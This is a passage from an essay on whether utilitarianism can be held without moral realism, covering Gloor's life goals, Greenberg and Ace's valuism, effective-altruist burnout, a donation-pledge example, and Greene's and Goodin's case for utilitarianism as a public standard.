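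This helps Ngo answer the charge that his exceptions are ad hoc, meaning that the only reason for them is that the theory gave an unwelcome answer. The reason for "Don't run your friendships by calculation" is that friends can usually tell when you do, and it hurts them. Ngo also says he would refuse to murder one person to save many in the standard thought experiments, even if nobody else were affected. He thinks that people do more good overall if they are firmly set against murder, and that they can't set this commitment aside for a special case. Greene, by contrast, is ready to dismiss such cases as unrealistic.

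Another of Ngo's exceptions is harder to defend. If a world with more happy people is better, then deciding not to have a child looks a bit like letting one die. Ngo rejects this conclusion, and suggests that we endorse policies that lead to more happy lives without pressing individuals to have children. There may be an independent reason to avoid such pressure, since it can make people miserable, but he mainly appeals to how clear the intuition is.

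Ngo also discusses wireheading. He thinks maximising any single quantity causes trouble, because the maximum will probably lie at some extreme that human intuitions weren't built for. Maximising pleasure leads to Alexander's machines. Maximising satisfied preferences could mean raising children whose strongest desire is to have their books in alphabetical order. So he defines welfare loosely, as whatever good lives have more of than bad ones. This is sensible for decisions about malaria or hospital budgets, where any reasonable definition gives the same answer. But it brings back the redundancy problem for the wireheaders, since we have to decide which lives are good before we know what to maximise.

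For the extreme cases that remain, Ngo proposes treating ethics more like science than logic. A single contradiction ruins a logical system, but scientists often keep a good theory that conflicts with some observations. He cites a proof by the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius that every theory about the value of populations must accept at least one of several conclusions that most people find unacceptable. If every theory has anomalies, they are not enough reason on their own to reject utilitarianism.

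But scientists can find out by observation which anomalies matter. When Uranus strayed from the orbit that Newton's theory predicted, astronomers kept the theory, supposed that an unknown planet was pulling on Uranus, and found Neptune in 1846. When Mercury strayed too, some astronomers looked for another planet but never found one, and Einstein's theory later explained the orbit without it. No observation can show whether the theory or the intuition is wrong about wireheading. A person can only think harder about it and see whether they still have the intuition.

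### Simplicity and fit

A commenter called Max, replying to Alexander, described a method of moral theorising that resembles fitting a curve to data. You start with cases where your intuitions are clear and look for a fairly simple rule that matches them. Then you test the rule on other clear cases and use it where your intuitions are unclear. A rule with a separate clause for every intuition fits perfectly but doesn't help with a new case. Each exception a utilitarian adds improves the fit but complicates the rule. With enough exceptions, a plain list of duties like Ross's may do better.

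A moral realist can explain why simplicity should count in a theory's favor. Zhao gives an argument along these lines in *Can Moral Anti-Realists Theorize?* Suppose we know that ten kinds of act, such as injuring people and breaking promises, are all wrong. If ten unrelated duties explain this, each could have held or not, so there were 2¹⁰ (1,024) possible combinations, only one of which matches what we know. If a single feature makes acts wrong, and there are ten candidates, there were only ten possibilities. Unless the single-feature theory was very implausible to begin with, it is now more likely to be true than the ten-duty theory. If our intuitions are unreliable, it may still be more likely even when it contradicts some of them.

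Someone who thinks there are no moral truths can't use this argument, and Zhao finds the alternatives weak. One is that following a theory is convenient, but most people make everyday moral judgements without effort, while working out total welfare can go on indefinitely. Another appeals to fairness. The philosopher Shelly Kagan imagines a slaveholder who finds that a rule based on skin colour matches his intuitions about whom to help. Kagan infers that a distinction needs a deeper justification than a match with someone's intuitions. Zhao replies that most people think drowning someone is worse than failing to rescue them, and go on thinking so even if they can't find a deeper reason. Every theory also has to stop justifying its distinctions at some point, and a utilitarian stops at the difference between more welfare and less.

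The last alternative is personal taste. The philosopher Jonathan Bennett said he wanted general principles because he wished "to be whole and interconnected in my person". Zhao thinks it would be overbearing to condemn other people because of such a wish. That is a good point against a utilitarian who blames others for not killing one person to save five, but it doesn't apply to one who only wants to organise her own values.

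Zhao counts truths about people's attitudes as moral truths, so his argument allows a subjectivist to look for the simplest account of what she approves of. But she has little reason to expect a simple answer, since evolution, her parents and her culture shaped her attitudes. So neither she nor a non-cognitivist should overrule a firm intuition just because utilitarianism is elegant.

Zhao concludes that without moral realism, moral philosophy may have to leave everything roughly as it is, apart from some local repairs. But local repairs can have large effects. The official who moves her million gives up no conviction she would defend on reflection. Someone who notices how much more good their donations would do elsewhere may have to change a great deal.

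### Why organise intuitions at all?

A person who thinks there is no moral truth could just follow her intuition in each case and say "whatever" when a philosopher points out a conflict. Carlsmith takes this response seriously, and doubts that a mere liking for tidy values could justify giving away one's savings. Moral realism doesn't fully settle the question either, because a person who knows the moral facts may still wonder what to do, as Clarke-Doane (2026) argues in *Comments on Williamson's Good as Usual*. In a second essay, *Seeing more whole* (2023), Carlsmith suggests that a person who examines her values learns what she already is and what she can be, and can then choose what to become.

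Some combinations of values are impossible to hold. Many people think it wrong to let a nearby child drown to avoid ruining an expensive suit. They also think it fine to buy the suit instead of donating the money to save a distant child, and they see no morally important difference between the two cases. These three judgements contradict each other, and a person can't keep them all by saying she doesn't mind being inconsistent, because she will either blame the person who buys the suit or not.

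The repugnant conclusion also arises from a conflict between intuitions, and not only from adding up welfare. Compare three worlds:

| World | People | Welfare of each person |
|---|---|---|
| A | 5 billion | 100 |
| A+ | the same 5 billion, plus 995 billion others | 101 for the first group, 1 for the others |
| Z | 1,000 billion | 2 |

A+ seems better than A, because everyone in A gains and the extra people have lives worth living. Z seems better than A+, because the same number of people have more welfare in total and share it equally. So Z should be better than A, but most people would much rather have A. In a later book review, Alexander said he would refuse to play "the philosophy game" and would stay in World A with its happy billions. Carlsmith agrees that nobody can force him to give up that choice. But Alexander then has to reject one of the first two comparisons or accept circular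 preferences, and he is better off knowing this before he criticises anyone else's theory.

Carlsmith illustrates the rest of his answer with an example about animals. You are eating a pork chop when a friend tells you about a man who has kept his dog for months in a crate where it can't roll over, and who plans to kill and eat it. You are horrified. Then you remember that farmers keep pigs in much the same way, and you hardly care about the pigs. On reflection, you realize that you care about the animals your culture happens to care about. A realist might call this a bias, but all your concerns have causes, so having a cause can't be enough to discredit a concern.

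You can still think about the dog again and ask what upset you. If it was the suffering, the pig suffers too. Perhaps your feelings about pigs will change. If they don't, you can put down the pork chop anyway, and Carlsmith thinks this choice would partly settle what you care about. Someone else might decide that loyalty to a companion animal was what mattered, and keep eating pork. So this is an argument for examining your values, and it favours utilitarianism only if those values are fairly utilitarian.

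Examining intuitions can also make a person less sure of a simple theory. One of Carlsmith's friends gave up total utilitarianism for the view that ethics is "a big mess", and many people find it a relief to value several things at once. Carlsmith sympathises, but thinks they lose some self-knowledge. A total utilitarian has a clear goal, but someone who says only that her values are complicated may not know what she is working for. If she falls back on common sense, she is trusting whatever shaped it.

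Alexander's scientist could examine his reaction to the wireheaders in the same way. They may disgust him only because they are strange. One commenter pointed out that their world resembles many ideas of heaven. If the disgust fades when he thinks about this, he should build them the better machine. But he may still think that a life without love or curiosity is poor, even for people who want nothing else. In that case utilitarianism should give way, at least if it measures welfare by pleasure or satisfied preferences, because he values something that neither measure includes.

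## Can someone adopt utilitarianism as a personal goal, and how much would it ask?

Someone who has examined her values and found them fairly utilitarian can make total welfare a personal goal, and it can matter to her as much as any duty. She will almost certainly care about other things too, so she has to decide how much of her life the goal should take up. She may set a limit, but she should be honest with herself about why.

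### Goals and plans

Lukas Gloor, who has written a series of forum posts against moral realism, treats utilitarianism as a possible life goal. He defines a life goal as something a person wants for its own sake and has learned to pursue strategically. Someone with such a goal tries not to drift away from it, pursues it wherever they can and not only at work, and looks for better ways to achieve it, even if that means changing their habits.

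Gloor contrasts life goals with life plans, which people follow mostly to meet needs such as status or company. A doctor may care a great deal about saving lives on the ward but never ask whether another job, or a donation abroad, would save more. Gloor counts this as a life plan. A nurse who gives away a third of her salary is closer to having a life goal, at least if she checks what the money achieves.

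Life goals and plans come from the same needs. The nurse may have started giving because her friends did and she liked their approval. If that was all, she would stop when they lost interest, as people do with passing preferences. She has a life goal once she cares enough about the people she helps to carry on without the approval. Gloor adds that people often see a change of plan as part of growing up, while someone who has lost a life goal may say her past self feels like a different person. He also requires that she has *successfully* adopted the goal, because some people work at believing they care while still serving their own needs.

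Gloor thinks people choose life goals much as they choose between a weekend of skiing and a weekend at home. They picture both futures and redescribe them until one feels like their own. If they settle on skiing, they come to see a warm weekend indoors as lazy and boring, and being cold and tired as a chance to train resilience. Someone drawn to utilitarianism similarly pictures a life organised around helping strangers, and may come to see its demands as part of what makes it worthwhile. He admits that people can also rationalise by redescribing things this way.

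### Chosen and imposed goals

Gloor thinks a chosen goal can matter as much as an imposed one. Singer's comparison between a child drowning in a nearby pond and a child dying abroad troubles people whether or not they believe in moral facts. They can ask what sort of person they want to be, and then feel that the money for each luxury could have helped someone instead. Gloor also imagines that we might have a reason to clap our hands three times every Friday that has nothing to do with anything we care about. It is hard to see how obeying it would give anyone's life meaning, so a goal doesn't become important just by coming from outside us.

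A realist can reply that saving children is nothing like clapping, because children's suffering really matters. But the nurse also acts because of the suffering, which would hurt the children whatever goal she chose. She isn't helping them in order to have a goal. Her difference from the realist would show only if she stopped caring, because the realist could then say that she still had a reason to help, and Gloor could not.

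One reader told Gloor that calling morality a "personal life goal" makes it sound more optional than it feels. Gloor accepted the suggestion, and his account allows for it, since he says that adopting a life goal may not feel like a decision. Some people find that they can't contemplate living any other way, and Williams's integrity objection has little force against them.

### Who counts when we decide who will exist?

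Even a committed utilitarian has to decide what her goal implies for people who don't exist yet. Many philosophers look for an axiology, a theory that ranks outcomes by how good they are. In *Population Ethics Without Axiology*, Gloor denies that there is an objective one. He thinks things are good only in relation to somebody's interests or goals. He borrows Johann Frick's analogy between having children and making promises. If you make a promise, you should keep it, but that gives you no reason to make more promises just to keep them. Similarly, if you have a child, the child's happiness matters, but it doesn't follow that you should have more happy children.

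Gloor then separates two kinds of morality. The minimal kind, "don't be a jerk", tells everyone to respect other people's interests and goals. The ambitious kind is for people who want to do the most altruistic thing they can. As long as we know who will exist and what they want, ambitious morality in practice looks much like utilitarianism based on preferences. When our choices affect who will exist, Gloor finds at least three defensible ways to continue:

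- Concentrate on people who exist or will exist anyway, and apply only minimal morality to the rest.
- Give possible people equal attention, and put first those who would be glad to have a happy life.
- Give possible people equal attention, and put first those who wouldn't mind never existing but would mind a miserable life.

Suppose a foundation can either cure 1,000 living people, who would each gain 10 units of welfare, or pay for a colony where 1,000 new people will be born. Of these, 990 would have lives worth 50 units each, and 10 would have terrible lives worth minus 100 each. The cure adds 10,000 units and the colony adds 48,500. Someone with the second view would fund the colony, and the others would fund the cure. If the colony were free, someone with the first view could permit it, since Gloor lets parents have as many children as they like if they can expect them to be happy.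 Someone with the third view would still object because of the ten terrible lives.

Gloor compares this with athletic fitness. A sprinter, a marathon runner and someone who exercises for heart health have different ideas of fitness, and none of them is mistaken, but a person who never exercises isn't fit by any of their standards. Someone who wants to be fit has to choose which kind of fitness to pursue or accept that the goal is vague.

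This approach makes the repugnant conclusion somewhat less troubling. If the 5 billion happy people of World A already exist, minimal morality forbids turning their world into World Z, with its huge population of barely happy people, unless enough of them agree. If nobody exists yet and we are choosing settlers for a distant galaxy, people with different ambitious moralities may choose differently.

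A commenter objected that someone can have an axiology, a ranking of outcomes by value, without thinking it objective. For example, she might personally value pleasure wherever it occurs, regardless of what the people feeling it want. Gloor agreed, and said a more accurate title would have been "population ethics without an *objective* axiology". So a utilitarian who doesn't believe in moral truth can keep her axiology, including the total view, as long as she presents it as her own.

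Gloor adds that someone who adopts utilitarianism as a personal goal must not pursue it at the expense of minimal morality, for example by forcing people into pleasure machines. He says minimal morality has its own authority, but he never fully explains the source of that authority, and he concedes that minimal morality's reach is vague. Most people have good reason to want such a rule. But a utilitarian who could do more good by breaking it will want a reason to keep it, and without moral facts, that reason has to come from something else she cares about.

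### Does anyone value only welfare?

Greenberg and Ace (2023), in *Valuism*, recommend a broader goal. Spencer Greenberg, who hosts the podcast *Clearer Thinking*, calls it his life philosophy: find out what you value for its own sake, then look for effective ways to get more of it. In another essay in the series, he and Amber Dawn Ace apply this to effective altruism, a movement of people who try to do as much good as they can with their time and money. Many of its members call themselves utilitarians, and in a poll Greenberg ran on Twitter, more than half of those who replied said they were not moral realists. Greenberg and Ace think the two positions fit together badly. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

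1. Someone who says "only total welfare matters" is either describing what she values or saying what she should value.
2. As a description, it is almost certainly false. People also value their own happiness, their families and friends, and often the truth. Evolution would have weeded out anyone who didn't.
3. If there are no moral truths, it is unclear what "should" could mean in the second case, and the answers people have proposed are weak.
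4. So someone who denies moral truth and says that only welfare matters is usually either wrong about her own values or not making sense.

To test the second premise, they ask whether you would let someone you love suffer terribly for a 1% chance of sparing 101 strangers the same suffering. On average, this spares 1.01 people while one suffers, so a strict utilitarian should accept. Hardly anyone would feel this was a good trade. Similarly, few people would prefer a universe of tiny, mindless robots having orgasms to a slightly less happy one full of intelligent beings with projects of their own.

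The second premise is very plausible, but it refutes only people who claim to be moved by nothing except benevolence. Smart never claimed that. His benevolent person feels sick at what the sheriff does but still decides that benevolence should come first.

The third premise is the weak one. A commenter on the essay pointed to constructivism, the view that there can be real "shoulds" even though they come from our own attitudes. Some constructivists distinguish values a person endorses from values she merely has, and it can make sense to act only on the values she endorses. Suppose the nurse notices that she cares more about her good-looking patients. She doesn't care about looks as a means to anything else, and the preference remains after she notices it. But she doesn't want to be a nurse who cares about looks, so she gives the preference no weight when she decides whom to see first. When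 she says she should ignore it, we understand what she means.

So a person can reasonably endorse one value over others that she also feels. Greenberg and Ace could answer that the nurse values fairness too, and is just acting on the stronger of two values. But she needn't feel fairness more strongly, and she may have to resist the other feeling every day.

### What does endorsement rest on?

In *Trying to convince Spencer to be a utilitarian (with Tyler John)*, Greenberg (2025) puts this question to a philosopher who shares his anti-realism. John calls utilitarianism the best expression of his considered values and recommends it to others because he likes it. He gives Greenberg about a one in 20 chance of becoming a utilitarian after working through all the arguments. Greenberg can understand endorsing a theory because of a proof, but John offers none, so Greenberg suspects that endorsement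 is just another thing John values.

John used to assume that he should do whatever he endorsed after careful reflection. After his partner died in 2022, he found that he cared deeply about carrying out her wishes, though this made little sense under his theory. He now describes the utilitarian part of himself and the rest as roommates who have to find a way to get along.

John's story supports Greenberg and Ace's view of what people are like, and he had spent ten years on the arguments. But it doesn't show that endorsement is irrelevant, because John still had to decide, by thinking about it, how much weight to give his theory. Greenberg may be right that endorsement is one more value, but it is a value about what to do with the others, and a person who has it won't want to settle every conflict by asking which feeling is strongest. As John told him, "follow your intrinsic values" is itself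 advice about how to live. Greenberg replied that people can take or leave that advice, and an anti-realist utilitarian has to say the same about utilitarianism.

Someone who endorses utilitarianism can still end up pretending that it is their only goal. If a father says that his special love for his daughter is a bias he would rather not have, we can ask whether he would take a pill to remove it. If he recoils, he endorses the love, and utilitarianism is at most one of his goals. I suspect the same is true of most people who say that only welfare matters. Greenberg (2018) argued in *Intrinsic Values* that most people don't know everything they value.

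The commenter added that welfare may still dominate many decisions for people who accept that they have several values, because they care about it a lot and can often do a lot about it. For example, if a woman has £1,000 to give away, a choir could use it to produce 10 units of beauty, while a health charity could produce 200 units of welfare. Even if she thinks a unit of beauty is worth ten units of welfare, the choir's beauty is worth only 100 units of welfare to her, so the health charity is the better choice. This is a good argument about where to donate, but it applies less to whether she should miss her daughter's birthday, because she couldn't get more of what she values there somewhere else.

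Greenberg replied that his target was what effective altruists actually believe, and that few of them had given him arguments like the commenter's. That may well be true, but it doesn't show that their position is incoherent. The two sides are quite close in practice, because Greenberg and Ace expect that nearly all effective altruists who took their advice would still spend much of their time and energy improving the world.

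### The evidence on burnout

Greenberg and Ace also warn that people who deny their other values can suffer severe burnout. As evidence, Greenberg says he has seen this happen quite a few times, and the essay links to one personal account and one theory.

Tyler Alterman describes his own experience in *Effective altruism in the garden of ends*. He had read that $800 could save a child's life. He thought he could raise that much in the time it took to watch a film, and concluded that watching one made him a murderer. He worked 12 to 14 hours a day and gave up art, old friends and the hope of becoming a father. When he began to tire, he allowed himself films and poetry again, but only so that he could work better, and they no longer refreshed him. He spent most of 2018 to 2021 lying in bed. He recovered after he looked for the source of his obligation and found only his own wish to help, which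 he could then treat as one wish among several.

The theory comes from Strohl's *My Model Of EA Burnout*. Strohl thinks effective altruists usually burn out because they spend years serving the values they think they should have and neglect the ones they do have. This fits Alterman's case well, but so do other explanations, including long working hours. In the comments, one reader blamed a mismatch between how responsible people feel and how much power they have, and Strohl then added a note that the theory was incomplete. Another reader reported about twenty conversations over five years, mostly with established members of the movement, many of whom said burnout had wrecked at least a year of their lives. A third remarked that social workers complain of burnout a lot too.

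None of these sources compares effective altruists with people in similar jobs, or utilitarians who deny their other values with utilitarians who don't. So the evidence shows that some people have suffered badly in this way, but not how common it is or how much of it their philosophy caused. Alterman tried scheduling fun for the sake of the cause and it didn't work for him, which counts against the claim that a utilitarian can always avoid burnout that way.

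A commenter told Alterman that he had been essentially right during his worst period, because nobody should give their own experiences more weight than other people's. A moral realist can consistently say this, since living by a moral truth may make someone miserable. But Alterman found no good philosophical grounds for devaluing the other things he loved, so he had no reason to keep living as he had during that period.

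### The 10 per cent pledge

John distinguishes several views of how much utilitarianism demands. Classical utilitarianism requires a person to always do the most good she can. A satisficing utilitarian thinks she only has to do enough good, but must then explain how much is enough. A scalar utilitarian ranks acts as better or worse and draws no line between right and wrong. A realist can hold any of these views, so realism alone doesn't make utilitarianism demanding. But a realist has to find out which view is true, whereas someone who adopts utilitarianism as a personal goal can decide how much of her life to give it.

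Suppose a couple with two children have £60,000 a year after tax and pledge 10 per cent to a charity that saves a life for every £4,000. (The figures are invented.) They give £6,000 and save 1.5 lives a year. If they lived on £36,000 and gave the rest, they would save 6. According to classical utilitarianism, they act wrongly every year, and would probably still act wrongly if they lived on £36,000. The couple can answer that they care about their children's music lessons as well as about strangers, and that they have decided to give 10 per cent.

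The figure is partly arbitrary, since nothing important changes between 9 and 11 per cent. It also isn't a very good measure of sacrifice, because a household on £20,000 will miss £2,000 far more than one on £200,000 will miss £20,000. But a round number is easy to remember, and the couple can tell at the end of the year whether they kept to it.

They might set a limit for either of two reasons. One is that they couldn't keep up anything higher. If they gave £24,000 a year and stopped from exhaustion after five years, they would have given £120,000, while £6,000 a year for 30 years comes to £180,000. A strict utilitarian can accept this limit, but only while they can't keep up a higher amount. If they could manage £10,000 a year for 30 years, they would give £300,000, so they should raise the pledge. If the nurse really counts her own welfare no more than anyone else's, she must be relying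 on a reason like this to keep two thirds of her salary.

The other reason is that they care more about their own family. This limit can be principled too, but the couple have to accept what it implies. Suppose a £4,000 holiday gives the family 5 units of welfare, and the same money could have saved a life worth 2,000 units. By choosing the holiday, they treat their own welfare as worth at least 400 times a stranger's. Few people would say that aloud, and the couple might prefer to say that they don't weigh every purchase this way, but set aside one part of their income for strangers and another for themselves. That is a reasonable way to live with several values, but it makes them utilitarians only about the part for strangers.

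They can find out which reason they have by asking whether they would give more if they knew it wouldn't exhaust them. If they wouldn't, burnout isn't the reason for their limit. Either answer is a better basis for the pledge than stopping wherever giving starts to hurt, because a goal that never requires more than they feel like giving doesn't guide them.

### When keeping the goal becomes expensive

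Three years later, the couple want to extend their kitchen, but doing so would conflict with their pledge. Nobody imposed the pledge on them, so it seems they can drop it. If they can, it is hard to see how the pledge guides them in the cases where they need guidance.

People can't revise their goals entirely at will. The couple can easily cancel their standing order, but they can't simply decide to stop caring that children die. On Gloor's account, having a life goal also includes wanting to protect it from drift, so they could agree in advance to review the pledge only once a year, or tell their friends about it. If one of them loses a job and their income falls to £35,000, they will owe £3,500 instead of £6,000, so they needn't abandon the pledge because they earn less.

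Gloor mentions marriage as a goal that two people can share for life. The commitment gets many couples through bad years, though nobody thinks a moral fact requires them to marry each other. This is encouraging for someone who adopts utilitarianism as a personal goal, but the comparison is incomplete. A husband who wants to leave has to face his wife, while a donor who spends the money on the kitchen instead never has to face the children the charity would have saved.

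Protecting a goal too much is also dangerous. Alterman guarded his so well that for years he couldn't see what was wrong with it. Gloor allows for goals that leave room for second thoughts, such as doing whatever one would favour after long, careful reflection, though he warns that reflection may not lead to a single answer. The couple would be sensible to hold firm to the pledge from month to month but stay open to arguments about whether it is the right one.

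They can then ask whether they would still approve of a change once the temptation had passed. They probably would if they cut the pledge to look after a sick parent. If they cut it because the neighbours have a nicer kitchen, they may well regret it a year later, and knowing this gives them a reason to keep the pledge now. But suppose they drop the pledge, look back calmly after ten years, and are glad. A realist could still tell them that they had a duty to the children. Someone who treats utilitarianism only as a personal goal can say that she wishes they had kept giving, but not that their own goal still requires it, because they no longer have that goal.

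## Can utilitarianism settle disputes between groups with different values?

A couple who pledge a tenth of their income to charity can explain their goal to the neighbours, but they can't expect the neighbours to pay for it. Governments, however, have to make laws for people with very different values. In his dissertation, *The Terrible, Horrible, No Good, Very Bad Truth about Morality* (2002), Joshua Greene proposes that all these people should judge laws and policies by total happiness, even though he thinks no moral theory is true. This works fairly well for groups that already agree to judge a policy by its effects on people's lives, but much less well for groups that disagree about whether anything else should matter or whose lives should count.

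### Why Greene wants people to stop claiming moral truth

Greene says that a child picks up the local morals much as she picks up the local language, and after a few years her moral reactions are automatic. She feels she can simply see that some acts are wrong. This suits a small community where everyone has learned much the same morals, but Greene says that human moral psychology "doesn't scale well". Children still grow up with one or two parents in one neighbourhood, and as adults they share laws, markets and weapons with people who learned different morals.

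Greene thinks belief in moral truth makes these disputes worse. If you and I want different things, we may be able to compromise. But if I also think I am plainly right, I have to explain why you can't see it, and I will probably decide that you are dishonest or wicked. Greene gives the example of a teenage criminal on the witness stand. A conservative sees a boy who badly needs discipline and concludes that liberals don't believe in responsibility, while a liberal sees a boy who has had a hard life and concludes that conservatives don't care about people.

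Greene wants people to drop words like "wrong" and "rights" from public arguments. Someone who opposes capital punishment should say that she opposes it, that it is a poor deterrent, that courts struggle to apply it without racial bias, and that nobody can undo a mistaken execution. "And then say no more," he adds. Other people can check most of these claims.

Greene's evidence comes mainly from diplomats and negotiators. Roger Fisher, who directed the Harvard Negotiation Project, wrote that calling the enemy in Vietnam murderers helped to rally support at home but made the enemy less willing to listen. The historian Arthur Schlesinger thought that nations on a moral crusade may not know when to stop, unlike nations pursuing their own interests. Greene admits that this evidence is personal experience, not measurement, and psychologists have since run experiments on moral belief and conflict.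 The advice is also partly about tone, since a negotiator can believe that her side is right but judge it unwise to say so.

Weaker groups might also lose bargaining power if people stopped appealing to moral rights. Greene points out that governments nearly always claim a moral right when they attack their neighbours. But the victims claim one too, and people without an army or many votes may have little else to bargain with.

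Each group also does best if the others soften first. A group that is sure it is right has an advantage in bargaining, just as a buyer who convinces a car dealer that she won't budge is more likely to get her price. Everyone suffers from the stubbornness, so Greene compares belief in moral truth to pollution. He doesn't think a law could solve this problem. He hopes that as people read about the science of human nature for its own sake, they will become less sure of their moral feelings.

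### A common currency

People who give up claims to moral truth still need a way to compare policies. Greene recommends utilitarianism as a public standard, though not for every part of life, with welfare measured by happiness. His main reason is that nearly everyone already gives happiness some weight, whereas Hare thought the meaning of "ought" led to utilitarianism. Someone who supports legal abortion can admit that a ban would have some good effects, and an opponent can admit the same about keeping it legal. They may disagree about the balance, but they can discuss the same harms and benefits, so Greene calls happiness a "common currency."

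Greene's other reason is that he predicts people will find it silly to insist that others respect their feelings about rights and duties once they learn how evolution and upbringing produced those feelings, and that the feelings don't reveal moral facts. He expects concern for happiness to remain. He denies that this would make utilitarianism true, since a theory doesn't become true just because well-informed people would agree on it.

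Greene has no data for the prediction, and says that too few people have the right knowledge to be studied. The examples we have don't support the prediction. Spencer Greenberg denies moral truth and uses evolution to explain what people value, but he is not a utilitarian. Greene writes that he knows he is selfish and why, but is still selfish. If learning where selfishness comes from doesn't weaken it, learning where our feelings about promises come from may not weaken them either. Kahane's objection to Singer applies here too, since concern about suffering also has an evolutionary explanation.

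The appeal to shared values is more promising, but it proves less than Greene needs. Kraaijeveld and Sauer (2018), in *Metamorality without Moral Truth*, set out the argument as it appears in his later work:

1. All else being equal, everyone prefers more happiness to less.
2. All else being equal, people care about other people's happiness as well as their own.
3. So, all else being equal, people prefer more happiness in total.
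4. If we drop the words "all else being equal", we get utilitarianism.

The first three steps are plausible for most people, but the fourth assumes an answer to the question the groups are arguing about. A councillor may want her town to be happier and still refuse to make it happier by breaking a promise. Greene accepts that everyone is only "in part" a utilitarian.

Happiness isn't the only value that different groups share. In *Moral Tribes*, Greene (2013) tells a story about several tribes of herders, none of which lets ordinary members lie, steal or hurt each other at will. So a ban on lying could be part of the common currency too. Greene's best answer is that a list of shared values doesn't settle what to do when two of them conflict, while adding up happiness gives an answer every time. That is an advantage for a council that has to vote tonight. But other rules, such as Rawls's rule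 of putting the worst off first, also give an answer.

### Three defences against counterexamples

Greene knows that utilitarianism is unpopular. He says it "has something for everyone to hate", and he has three ways of defending it.

He tests them on a case from the philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson. A surgeon has five patients who will each die without a new organ. The surgeon could save all five by killing a healthy man and sharing out his organs. Almost everyone thinks this would be wrong, but utilitarianism seems to favour it because five people would live and one would die.

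Greene's first defence is that utilitarianism doesn't tell a surgeon to kill one person and give his organs to five others. One surgeon could hardly do five transplants alone, people would look for the missing man, and the patients would ask where their organs came from. If the story got out, people everywhere would be afraid to see a doctor. If there were a 10 per cent chance of that happening, and 1,000 people would then die for lack of treatment, the expected loss would be 100 lives, against a net gain of only four from the operation.

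The second defence is to explain the intuition away as a useful reaction that is unreliable in unusual conditions. Peter Singer has argued that parents of a newborn with a severe and incurable disease should sometimes be allowed to end its life, and many people find this appalling. Greene replies that natural selection would have given us a strong reaction against killing infants in any circumstances, so the reaction is weak evidence about this case. However, he grants that someone could know this and keep the intuition without contradicting herself.

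The third defence answers critics who change the story so that the first no longer works. Suppose the surgeon is Superman, who can do all the operations himself and never get caught. Greene replies that a public standard doesn't have to cover Superman. A moral realist wants a theory that is true in every possible case, so one wrong verdict refutes it. Greene only wants a guideline that works in the world we live in, where a law that let surgeons kill patients at their own discretion would clearly do harm.

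Greene says the same about Robert Nozick's utility monster, a creature that gets enormous pleasure from eating people. If each victim loses 1,000 units of welfare and the monster gains 5,000, total welfare is highest when the monster eats everyone. Greene writes "Who Cares?", since there are no such monsters and probably never will be.

### Can a guideline ignore strange cases?

As a guide to action, utilitarianism can ignore some fantastic cases, just as the highway code can ignore flying cars. The political philosopher Robert Goodin, in *Utilitarianism as a Public Philosophy* (1995), agrees with Hare that our intuitions are not built for such cases.

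Greene can also explain why utilitarianism looks worse in stories than in real life. When a practice causes a lot of misery, people tend to develop moral rules against it. Drunk driving, for example, didn't seem so terrible until people had seen the results, and now they accept harsh penalties for it. So ordinary morality and utilitarianism often agree about familiar situations. Greene admits that they agree less often about new problems, which are the ones he most wants to solve.

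But strange cases also help people find out what they care about. If Superman's operation still horrifies you, you weren't objecting only because other patients would be frightened. This matters for real decisions, such as whether to build a new runway. Suppose the runway would save 2 million passengers some trouble, worth 0.1 units each, and ruin the lives of 1,000 residents, who would lose 100 units each. The passengers gain 200,000 units and the residents lose 100,000, so a utilitarian would build it. In *You Can't Learn About Morality from Brain Scans*, a review of *Moral Tribes*, the philosopher Thomas Nagel explains that Rawls objected to letting small benefits to many people outweigh a terrible loss to a few. Greene could suggest compensating the residents or question the numbers, but he couldn't dismiss the case as unrealistic, because governments do decide whether to build runways.

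Anyone else who offers a guideline can use the third defence. For example, a defender of strict rights can use it to ignore the hypothetical case in which only a murder will save a million people.

### The charge that it demands too much

Global poverty is real, so Greene can't dismiss this charge as a fantasy. In the dissertation he says that a strict utilitarian would have to spend nearly everything on strangers, and that a utilitarian government would give far more foreign aid than voters would tolerate. He concedes that we may need an ad hoc exception, but he prefers to treat human partiality as a constraint. Nobody blames you for failing to do what a storm made impossible, and perhaps it is also impossible for humans to be fully impartial.

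He says he can still hold impartiality as an ideal because, if he could rewire human minds so that people loved each other as they love themselves, he would. Perfect honesty is not an ideal for him because he would not make everyone perfectly honest. He wants people to be willing to lie to save a friend's life.

The comparison with the weather is weak, because a man who throws away a letter from Oxfam could usually have sent £20. Greene partly accepts this, since he says trying and failing to live up to an ideal is different from not trying. The comparison works better for governments. If voters would throw out any party that gave away a fifth of the budget, a minister who wants to help the poor has to work within that limit.

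In *Public Service Utilitarianism as a Role Responsibility*, Goodin (1998) argues that a private donor has to make up for everyone who gives nothing, while a government can make everyone contribute. Suppose a relief programme costs £1 billion in a country with 10 million taxpayers. If only one in 20 gives voluntarily, each donor has to find £2,000, whereas a tax would cost each person £100. Goodin accepts that even a fair share might sometimes be very heavy, but he asks why the poor alone should suffer when a situation is that tragic. He also argues that citizens and voters should think as utilitarians when they act in those roles. But his case for sharing the burden won't persuade voters who care mostly about their own country, and voters choose the government.

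### Is it a better theory for officials?

Goodin mainly argues that the features that make utilitarianism unattractive in private life are virtues in public officials. A father who cares no more about his own child than about a stranger's seems cold, but an official who sends disaster relief to her own children first is corrupt. We also want a minister to calculate before starting a war, though we don't want our friends to calculate before they do us a kindness. Goodin adds that utilitarians can still give particular people special responsibilities, because some good results depend on somebody having a definite duty to produce them. In *ロバート・グッディンの功利主義的責任論*, a study of Goodin's theory of responsibility, Murakami (2025) connects this idea with Goodin's concern for vulnerability.

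Officials also have to make general rules for people they don't know, and Goodin thinks this does a lot to protect individuals. Smart's sheriff could stop a riot by framing an innocent man, but a government that made this a policy couldn't keep it secret for long. Suppose burglars have a 50 per cent chance of punishment and honest people have none. If the courts start to punish honest people 10 per cent of the time, the difference shrinks from 50 percentage points to 40, and people have less reason to stay honest. Goodin doesn't deny that an official might do more good by framing someone on a single occasion, but he thinks it couldn't keep working as a policy.

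Someone who wants officials to serve the public can accept Goodin's argument whether or not she believes in moral truths. But groups with different values will also disagree about what an official's job is. Many people think, for reasons other than the long-term effects on crime, that a judge's job is to acquit the innocent even if a conviction would calm the crowd.

Groups with different values also disagree about how much officials should do. A review published by the Independent Institute, a free-market American think tank, remarks on how many activities Goodin would assign to the state. In *Moral Tribes*, Greene discusses the 2010 American law that required most people to have health insurance. He says that its fiercest opponents hated being forced, whatever legal form the forcing took. If officials may force people whenever this increases total welfare, these opponents have already lost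 the argument. Some opponents of the law argue on utilitarian grounds that compulsory schemes are wasteful and make people miserable, but many would still object to the scheme if it worked well.

### Automatic and manual thinking

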